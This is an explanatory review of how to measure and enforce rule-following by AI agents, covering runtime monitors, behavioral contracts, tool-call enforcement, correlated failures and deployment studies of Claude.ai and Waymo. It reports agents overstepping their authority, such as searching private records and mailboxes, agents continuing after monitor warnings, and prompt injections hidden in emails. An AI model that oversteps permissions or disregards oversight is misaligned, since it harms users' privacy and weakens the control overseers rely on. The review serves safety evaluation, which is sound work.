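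Their method has an advantage when developers are still revising a predicate. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, most versions of their method could reuse the same samples with errors of about 1% to 2%. Two methods that had focused sampling on the original definition had errors of about 60%, because they had rarely generated the stories that the new definition added.

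Importance sampling has a similar weakness even when the definition stays the same. If the altered model never produces a kind of failure that the original sometimes does, the estimate will be too low, and the samples may not show this. Some methods estimate the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on small models. A method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, while a less biased method usually did better when both errors counted equally. A developer who wants to support a claim such as "below 1 in 100,000" should prefer to overestimate.

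None of these experiments tested an assistant that uses tools over many steps. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user's replies, but the correction then becomes a product of factors from every turn of the conversation. Yang and colleagues warn that such products can become unstable over long sequences. Most of the methods also need access to the model's weights or internal activations, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

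A developer might need fewer tests if they split the rare event into stages. Suppose a proof about the payment software rules out every route to an unconfirmed payment except one, in which the assistant mistakes an ambiguous reply for a confirmation. If ambiguous replies occur in at most 1 in 1,000 episodes, and the assistant misreads at most 1% of those replies, the violation rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each bound, the developer could support both with 3,688 ordinary episodes that contain no ambiguous reply and 368 deliberately ambiguous ones that the assistant handles correctly. That is about 4,100 episodes instead of 299,572, but the result assumes that the proof covers every other route and that the test replies are as hard to interpret as real ones.

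## Experiments on agents held to written rules

Testing can show how often an agent breaks a rule, but developers also want to stop violations before they happen. Several groups have written rules in a form that software can check while an agent works, then measured what the agents did.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

The monitor in *ProbGuard*, first called Pro2Guard, starts from an expert's definition of an unsafe state. For example, a household robot is in an unsafe state if it stays out of the kitchen beyond a time limit while the stove is on. Three predicates describe whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of true and false values is one state of a Markov chain.

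The software records runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows another. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives that transition a probability of about 0.17. A model checker then computes, for every state, the probability of never reaching the unsafe state. During use, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt.

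The researchers tested the monitor on simulated household tasks carried out by an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Intervention | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
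| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings kept most of the agent's usefulness and removed about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes. But the agent stayed safe in only about 86% of cases, below the 0.9 threshold, because an agent can read a warning and continue anyway. Even the strictest setting left 2.6% of outcomes unsafe, more than the 1% that a 0.99 guarantee allows, and it stopped the agent from finishing most tasks.

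The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. The rules came from traffic law, such as stopping within ten seconds when a yellow light and a stop line are ahead. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned before the violation in all seven test scenarios. The longest warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before. Raising the threshold to 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate was then 100%, so the extra time is not evidence of better prediction.

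### What the monitor's guarantee assumes

*ProbGuard* also guarantees that, with enough traces, the safety probability computed from the learned chain is within a chosen distance of the true one, at a chosen confidence level. For a distance of 0.1 at 95% confidence, each household task would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The researchers used 30, and they say they were testing whether the warnings were useful, not certifying the chains.

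A distance of 0.1 is also too coarse for the target form. A computed probability of 0.99 would show only that the true probability is at least 0.89. The required number of traces grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance, so narrowing the distance to 0.01 would take about a hundred times as many traces.

Rare violations cause another problem. With raw counts, any transition that never occurred in the traces would have a probability of zero, so the software adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible. Suppose the traces pass through a state 30 times, three next states are possible, and the unsafe one never follows. The chain gives the unsafe state a probability of 1/33, or about 0.03, so even a perfect agent would appear to have at most a 0.97 chance of staying safe. For driving, this correction would have required an impractical number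 of traces, so the researchers returned to raw counts. This reduced the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 traces, but it also meant treating any violation absent from the traces as impossible.

The guarantee also assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A chain for the assistant might have a "waiting for confirmation" state that doesn't record whether the user has already refused once. If the assistant behaves differently after a refusal, more traces will make the estimated probabilities more precise but won't correct this omission. The traces also come from an agent without a monitor, so the learned probabilities don't describe how the agent behaves after a monitor warns it.

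### Hard rules, soft rules and recovery

In a chain with one unsafe state, all violations count the same. Agent Behavioral Contracts, a framework that Varun Bhardwaj introduced earlier in 2026, separates hard rules from soft ones. Breaking a hard rule once breaches the contract, but the agent may break a soft rule if it recovers soon enough. A contract also lists the conditions that must hold at the start, limits on the agent's authority (such as which tools it may use), and corrective actions for broken soft rules.

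In their second paper on the framework, Bhardwaj and colleagues define (p, δ, k)-satisfaction by two requirements over a session:

- With probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard rule at any step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules being met falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Here δ is a tolerated deviation. Bensalem and colleagues explain the same notation by calling 1 − δ a confidence level, which is a different claim. The definition contains no confidence level, so anyone who estimates p from tests has to add one.

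For the assistant, φ could be a hard rule, and five soft rules might cover matters such as a polite tone and short messages. With δ = 0.2 and k = 3, the assistant may break one soft rule at any time, and if it breaks two, it has three steps to get back to one. An assistant that breaks the same soft rule in every message still satisfies the contract. Deciding which rules are soft is therefore an ethical choice. For example, a confirmation is hardly informed unless the assistant shows the recipient's full name, though a rule requiring this may look like a matter of presentation.

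Bhardwaj's first paper tested seven models in 1,980 sessions, in which they complied with the hard rules 88% to 100% of the time. The contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. According to the later paper, those agents had no means of reporting such violations, so the comparison measures the value of having a detector. The sessions average about 283 per model. If each session counts as one trial, even a perfect record falls just short of the 299 needed to claim a compliance rate of 0.99 at 95% confidence.

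### Combining guarantees for parts

Agents often work in chains where, for example, one reads the mail, another prepares a payment and a third sends it. To get a guarantee for the whole chain, the first version of the framework multiplies the guarantees of the agents and of the handoffs between them. Three agents and two handoffs at 0.99 each give 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. The tolerated deviations add up across the chain. Multiplying is justified only if, after a correct handoff, an agent's chance of keeping its contract doesn't depend on whether the previous agent kept its own.

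In a position paper from May 2026, Bensalem and colleagues give bounds that don't need this assumption. They propose three layers of checks. Before the agent observes its surroundings, the first layer compares its plan with the user's intent and with policy. The second checks whether the agent has permission to act in the current situation. The third supervises the action itself. They argue that one layer cannot do all three jobs because the necessary information becomes available at different times.

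If the layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three work is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

The union bound applies here too, so three layers with guarantees of 0.99 each give a combined guarantee of only 0.97. Without further assumptions, a developer who wants 0.99 for the whole system needs about 0.9967 from each layer.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter lower bound, which adds the probability that both layers fail for each pair of layers, but this formula is not valid. If all three layers fail together with probability 0.01 and never otherwise, each of the three pairs adds 0.01 and the formula gives 1, although the true probability is 0.99. Adding only the two largest pair probabilities corrects the error, because the probability that all three layers fail can't exceed the smallest pair probability.

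The paper's most informative formula multiplies the probability that the first layer works by the probability that the second works given that the first did, and by the probability that the third works given that the first two did. The formula is exact, but someone has to measure these conditional probabilities. The paper reports no experiment that measures them and lists estimating them as an open problem.

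### Two copies of one model

In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the independence assumption on 18,000 missions. In each mission, one agent passed its work to another on a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had met its contract, so errors by a judge model could not affect the result. The first agent always ran on the same Mistral model, while the second agent's model varied across three groups of 6,000 missions.

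| Second agent | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed, out of missions where either did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same model | 39% | 37% | 90.0% |
| A smaller model from the same company | 39% | 51% | 73.6% |
| A model from another company | 38% | 37% | 79.4% |

When the two agents were copies of one model, both failed on 36.3% of missions. Independent agents with the same failure rates would both have failed on 14.6%. The first agent's mistakes may have spoiled the second agent's input, but that can't explain the whole difference. In a smaller test, copies that never saw each other's output also failed together on about 83% to 85% of the missions where either failed.

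Using a different model reduced the overlap in failures. Choosing that model from a different company made no consistent difference once the researchers allowed for how often each model failed. The overlap of 73.6% is lower than 79.4% mainly because the smaller model failed alone so often. Even agents from different companies failed together more than twice as often as they would if their failures were independent, perhaps because the same tasks are hard for most models.

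The effect of shared failures depends on the second agent's role. When both agents must succeed, shared failures help. Multiplying the two copies' success rates predicts that both will succeed on 38% of missions, but both succeeded on 60%. Shared failures are harmful when the second agent is a safeguard. Suppose the assistant misreads 1% of replies as confirmations, and a second copy of the same model checks its reading and also errs on 1%. If the errors are independent, both copies make the mistake on 0.01% of replies. If the errors overlap as much as in the experiment, both make it on about 0.95%, so the check catches only about 5% of the misreadings. The experiment doesn't establish that rare errors overlap as much, since its agents failed on more than a third of missions, but a developer can't assume that they overlap less.

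### A guaranteed minimum without independence

The same paper offers a way to certify a group of agents from partial data. Suppose three agents each succeed 60% of the time, and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. All three could then succeed together anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5% of the time. The method searches every pattern of successes and failures consistent with the measurements, allowing for sampling error, and certifies the lowest rate of joint success.

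Richer data rule out more of these patterns. For four copies of one model on 717 missions, the success rates of single agents and pairs gave a certified minimum of 24.55% for how often all four succeed. Adding the success rates for every group of three raised this minimum to 41.16%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3% of the missions, and a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that count would be about 50%. Running the whole system and counting successes is therefore better where possible. The method is for systems whose parts have run together only in smaller groups.

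Fitting a standard statistical model of how the agents' failures are related can give a false guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a case in which such a model matches the rates for each agent and each pair but overestimates how often all three agents succeed. Its supposed 95% lower bound was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 missions and in 1% of those with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. Their own method gave a correct bound in all 1,600 simulations.

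Such a certificate covers one mix of tasks, one arrangement of agents and one version of each model. Upgrading a model invalidates it.

### Blocking tool calls that break a rule

Deterministic enforcement avoids estimating the agent's behaviour. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a program that stands between an agent and its tools. Its rules combine temporal logic with a fixed list of predicates, such as whether the agent is calling a given tool, how many times it has done so, and whether an amount is below a limit. One rule requires an approval before any refund and caps the refund at $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund, the program rejects the call before it takes effect and returns the reason to the agent.

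The researchers compared this method with others on simulated customer-service tasks in seven settings, including a bank and a library. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model.

| How the agent was held to the rules | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
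| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Its verdicts don't depend on how well the agent understands the rules.

The results depend on what the rules cover. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the same rules caught about 75%. Correcting the program's reading of whether the final action had succeeded, the most influential fact, raised this to only 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to cases no rule covered. In another test, attackers hid instructions in emails and other data to mislead the agent. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call. In some of these, for example, the attacker's text appeared in the agent's reply.

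An exact verdict can also depend mostly on an unimportant rule. On a different set of customer-service tasks, the model Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the setting, but it completed none on all four attempts without breaking a rule. Nearly all its successful runs broke a rule against sending the customer text and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed compliantly on all four attempts rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three settings. A satisfaction probability computed from the full list of rules would have mostly reflected message formatting.

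φ shows how easily a formal rule can miss its purpose. One of the printed formulas allows refunds only after a policy check. Applied to the assistant, the same formula would forbid payments until the user has confirmed, but one confirmation on Monday would then permit every payment for the rest of the session. A correct rule has to match each payment to its own confirmation, by amount and recipient. The program also recognises a confirmation by matching text patterns, and a pattern that looks for "yes" accepts "yes, but not this month".

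NVIDIA offers similar control in OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments. A supervisor outside the agent's environment checks each outgoing request and can allow a read while blocking a write to the same service. The assistant could then view a bank balance but not make a transfer. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords away from the agent, and a tool called the policy prover verifies which permissions a policy grants.

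The rules cover which program is acting, where its request goes, and what method and path it uses. An agent blocked by a restriction can propose a change to the policy, but a person has to approve it. This protects one part of human agency well, since the agent can't extend its own powers. But it doesn't ensure that the person understands the change, and someone who receives many proposals may start approving them without reading them.

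### Agents that take more than they need

An agent can stay within its technical permissions and still go further than the user intended. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 648 tasks for this behaviour. Each task can be completed within the agent's authority but also has a tempting shortcut outside it. In one task, the user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact details. An overstepping agent, without any attacker's involvement, also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

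The researchers tested 13 models and recorded an overstep whenever an agent made a tool call that was on a prepared list of violations. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with an overstep | Completed without an overstep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
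| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The more capable models overstepped more often. Overstepping was usually unnecessary, since at least one model completed 86.18% of the tasks without it. The model with the lowest overstepping rate rarely finished a task, so its rate is weak evidence of restraint. Size alone doesn't predict the rate, since the largest Qwen model overstepped less than several smaller ones. Adding a separate planning stage cut one model's rate from 61% to 8%, but the share of its compliant runs that succeeded fell from 94% to 23%.

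The oversteps also recurred on the same tasks. For the three models with the highest rates, tasks that produced an overstep at least once in four attempts did so in about 83% to 86% of attempts. Most of the risk therefore comes from the situation rather than chance in the model's output. A customer whose weekly errand contains such a shortcut would probably lose some privacy each week.

Cao and colleagues built a temptation into every task, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The boundaries also include unstated professional norms, so an agent may break a rule nobody gave it. One category, close to φ, covers risky actions that a reasonable professional would confirm first. A person who checked 20 tasks judged the compliant route feasible in 70% of them, so some tasks may be unfair. But the prepared lists omit any overstep the designers didn't think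 of.

### Which ethical rules the experiments reached

Rules kept their meaning best in translation when an institution had already turned them into procedures. The experiments represented broader concerns only through simpler substitutes.

| Concern | What the experiments checked | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying traffic law | Whether the car stops in time at a yellow light | Little, since the law is already close to a test |
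| Keeping a home safe | Whether the stove is on while the robot is away too long | Hazards that no predicate describes |
| Treating customers properly | Whether an approval comes before a refund, and whether the amount is within the limit | Whether the policy is fair |
| Respecting privacy | Whether the agent makes a call on a list of unauthorized ones | Unlisted intrusions, and whether the person would object |
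| Preserving human agency | Whether an approval precedes an action | Understanding, real alternatives and growing dependence |

A developer could reasonably argue about the number in each of the upper rows, because the predicate there is close to the rule, but even a perfect score in the lower rows would leave most of the ethical question unanswered.

No experiment produced evidence that an agent follows a broad ethical rule with probability 0.99. ContrAgent can block every listed call that its predicates identify, which is a stronger guarantee but covers much less than a broad rule. The tests also used simulated homes, roads, customers and mailboxes, so they don't measure how often real people understand what they approve.

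## Violation rates observed in deployed systems

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, studies ordinary use instead of simulations. It examines 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Its measure is closer to agency than φ is, but harder to apply.

### What the Claude.ai study counted

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They rated each conversation's potential to cause each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe.

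| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant leaves a minor factual error uncorrected | It supports a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user occasionally asks its opinion about values | The user regularly lets it decide what is right | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |
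| Action distortion | The user asks for direction on minor decisions | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across different areas of life |

This definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they are able to do. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. A customer who forgets how to dispute a bank charge might therefore fail the yearly test of errands without being disempowered under this definition.

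A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that had little to do with disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these for the three kinds of disempowerment potential and for four risk factors, such as emotional vulnerability and dependence on the assistant. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had occurred.

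Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Anthropic reports severe rates of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

In one common pattern, the assistant wrote complete messages to a user's partner or relative, and the user sent them as written. Some users later returned and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". These conversations satisfy φ because the user read and personally sent each message.

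### Why the study measured potential

A transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they did after the conversation ended. The researchers compare the problem to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to treatment and much of what the patient understands about their own health. The visit could disempower the patient, depending on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

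The study counted a distortion as actualised only if the conversation contained evidence of it, such as an action based on a false belief or regret about a message. It found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actualised action distortion in 0.018%, and no actualised value judgment distortion.

The researchers think these figures are probably too low. Someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant, and someone who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know it is false. Most users with signs of actualised reality distortion expressed continued belief rather than regret. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it would miss a person who acted on advice and mentioned the result in a later conversation.

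This argument is convincing about missed cases, but the figures are a lower bound only if there are few false alarms. The researchers checked these classifiers on just a handful of positive examples. They reason that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when they searched for those examples.

### One dataset, several verdicts

A developer could use the same data to claim that a system meets or misses a 0.99 threshold. The table adds up Anthropic's rounded rates for each severity level, counted per conversation.

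| What counts as a violation | Reality distortion | Value judgment distortion | Action distortion | At least 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential | 0.076% | 0.05% | 0.02% | Yes |
| Moderate or severe potential | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | Yes, for each kind separately |
| Any potential, including mild | 2.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% | No |

The separate rates are not enough to determine whether a single predicate covering all three kinds would pass. At the moderate level, its violation rate would be about 0.9% if the three kinds always occurred in the same conversations and about 1.9% if they never overlapped.

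Whether the claim holds also depends on which conversations it covers. The researchers estimated that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with below 1% of those about software. The table below uses Anthropic's chart, which shows a slightly higher figure for relationships.

| Topic | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actualised distortion |
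|---|---|---|
| Software development | Near 0% | Below 0.1% |
| Business and finance | 1.2% | Below 0.1% |
| Legal and government | 3% | Below 0.1% |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% | 0.34% |
| Society and culture | 6.2% | 0.65% |
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% | 0.57% |

If only actualised distortion counts as a violation, every topic passes. If moderate potential also counts, software is the only one of these six topics that passes. An overall average hides these differences between topics because about 40% of the conversations involved software development. A product with a violation rate of 8% in conversations about relationships and 0% in all others would pass if relationships made up 10% of its traffic (0.8% overall) and fail if they made up 15% (1.2% overall), even though the rate within each group stayed the same.

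The rates also rose with the severity of each risk factor. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. A developer's guarantee of 0.99 for the average user is therefore weaker for the people who are easiest to harm.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

To validate the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% agreement supports the general picture but is not reassuring for a yes-or-no test, because one level can separate a pass from a violation. Moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe. If the judge rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the reported 0.076%.

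False alarms could also account for the entire 0.076%. That rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, so the judge would only have to wrongly rate 1% of the conversations that passed the screen as severe. The validation sample is too small to rule this out, since even a perfect score on 50 conversations would leave a 95% upper limit of about 6% on the false-alarm rate. The usual correction for judge errors can't help much when the error rates are this uncertain.

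A separate test of the screening step used 5,000 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The screen kept almost 90% of the conversations that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on any scale. But it removed 78% of the feedback sample and nearly 93% of the main sample, so the two populations differ and the miss rate may differ too. The test also compared one Claude model with another, so it would not reveal cases that both misjudged.

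The published intervals account only for sampling error. For actualised reality distortion, the 95% interval is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, because the sample is very large. The researchers warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

The rate of severe reality distortion potential would exceed the 1% limit only if the process missed more than nine in ten real cases, which seems unlikely. The moderate-or-severe rate for action distortion is too close to the limit to tell whether it exceeds it. If the screen removed 12% of those cases, correcting for that alone would raise the rate from 0.9% to about 1.0%.

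### A rising rate that users seem to like

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

High-risk topics became more common during that period, but the rates also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, which a new model alone would not explain. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started giving feedback.

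Better models could also raise the measured rate without causing more harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If improvements eliminate 300 of the complaints, the same 50 disempowering conversations rise from 5% to about 7% of the total. The data can't separate these explanations, so the trend is a reason to keep measuring but not proof that Claude became more harmful.

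Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion (reality, value judgment and action). Approval fell below average when there were signs that value judgment or action distortion had actually occurred. It stayed above average when there were signs of actual reality distortion, probably because people who have adopted a false belief don't see a problem. These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

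Interviews suggest why users' approval of a chatbot is a poor measure of their agency. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in three countries for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her an investor presentation, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had made her far more capable overall. People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. Beacock and colleagues caution that feeling more capable may not lead to lasting capacity, which their interviews could not test.

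### Injury crashes as a sharper predicate

For Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, the predicate is whether anyone was injured in a crash involving one of its cars, which is much easier to check. Federal rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury, so the count doesn't depend on a language model to classify what happened.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. The 0.67 rate implies about 182 crashes, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. At 0.67, the risk of an injury crash on a five-mile ride is about 1 in 300,000, far below the 1% that a 0.99 guarantee would allow.

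Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault but leaves out those in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers exclude them too. It also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

The comparison depends heavily on the baseline. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. Its own rates are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56, but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

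An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found the opposite pattern, with crashes reduced by 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) reports an overall reduction of 68% over about 50 million miles. Both analyses favour Waymo, so the conclusion that its vehicles crash less often than human drivers looks solid, though the size of the advantage is uncertain.

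### Three cars in one construction closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

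Waymo said that the incidents involved no injuries or collisions. They therefore did not count as violations under the injury-crash predicate and did not affect the 82% figure. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the figure does not show how the cars compare with human drivers there.

A June recall report had already listed more than a dozen entries by Waymo vehicles into closed freeway work zones, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May, made changes and gradually resumed service from late July. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but the department pointed to "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", quoted by Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

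The repeated incidents support the department's interpretation. If each car independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a given closure, the chance of three particular cars all entering it would be one in a billion. A shared software weakness is a much more likely explanation, since it can affect every car that meets the same conditions while barely changing an average over millions of ordinary miles. Without a comparable rate for human drivers, the incidents do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways.

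The assistant that handles money and mail could fail in the same way if a bank changed its payment page. If 1% of payments go through that bank and the assistant skips every confirmation there for one day, the violation rate for the month is only about 0.03%.

More miles might not settle the matter, because the system keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's current software and vehicles may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Before it lifts the restriction, the department wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A developer could likewise require the assistant to pass a separate test on changed payment pages, even if customers rarely encounter them.

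## What a 0.99 bound guarantees over a long deployment

The figures for Claude.ai and Waymo describe past periods. A customer who gives an assistant access to a bank account cares about the years ahead, and what a 0.99 bound guarantees over those years depends mostly on the period the bound applies to.

Suppose the assistant carries out 100 tasks a month for ten years, or 12,000 tasks. The table shows the probability of no violation over the ten years when the 0.99 bound applies to different periods, assuming those periods are independent and equally risky.

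| The 0.99 applies to | No violation in a month | No violation in a year | No violation in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task | 0.37 | 0.000006 | Practically 0 |
| Each day | 0.74 | 0.026 | Practically 0 |
| Each month | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Each year | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All ten years | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

A developer could advertise any of these assistants as "99% safe". If that figure is daily, about 97% of customers will experience a violation within a year.

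For an agent to have a 0.99 probability of completing 1,000 episodes without a failure, its probability of failing in each episode can be at most about 1 in 100,000. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 episodes without a failure.

### Whether "always" can have a positive probability

The hazard is the probability of a first violation in the next step, given none so far. If the hazards are h₁, h₂ and so on, the probability of no violation through step T is

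(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)

If every hazard is at least some fixed ε above zero, this product is at most (1 − ε)ᵀ, which approaches zero as T grows. The probability that human agency is preserved forever is then zero, however small ε is. The limit is above zero only if the hazards have a finite sum and none of them equals 1.

| Hazard in month n | No violation in one year | No violation in ten years | No violation ever |
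|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% every month | 0.942 | 0.548 | 0 |
| 0.5% divided by n | 0.985 | 0.974 | 0 |
| 0.5% at first, then half as much each month | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Dividing by n isn't enough to keep the probability above zero forever, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the probability in that row would take about 10⁶⁰ months to fall to one half, so its eventual fall to zero has no practical importance. For a real product, a guarantee over a finite period is more informative than one over all time.

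Hazards can fall because developers fix faults as they find them, but usually not this fast. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give test data from a command and control system in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total time on test grew nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. They explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less. If that trend continued, the hazard would fall more slowly than 1/n, and the system would be certain to fail again.

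A different way to get a positive probability of staying safe forever is to make violations impossible from some point on. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that, for one class of randomly disturbed systems with a bounded set of safe states, this probability is positive only if there is a group of safe states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. A payment program that cannot contact the bank without a matching approval would keep the assistant inside such a group. An assistant that depends on reading every reply correctly has no such protection, since it could always misread the next one.

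### A fresh limit for every plan

An assistant that plans one month at a time, with a 0.01 limit on the risk of breaking a rule under each plan, can stay within that limit for ten years and still have only a 0.30 probability of breaking no rules in that time. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) notes that some planners limit risk only within a prediction window, which is typically shorter than the mission. Risk certificates can have the same limitation. *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026), which concerns a robot among moving obstacles, says that its certificate holds for one fixed plan, not for a robot that keeps changing plans.

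Replanning more often can increase the risk. Suppose the assistant makes a new 30-day plan every morning, each with a risk limit of 0.01. A plan can use the whole limit today, by asking only a terse question about a large batch of payments, and schedule perfect care for the other 29 days. If the assistant replaces it the next morning with another plan of the same shape, it never reaches the careful days. Every plan meets the limit, but the risk is 0.01 every day, and the probability of a year without a violation is 0.026.

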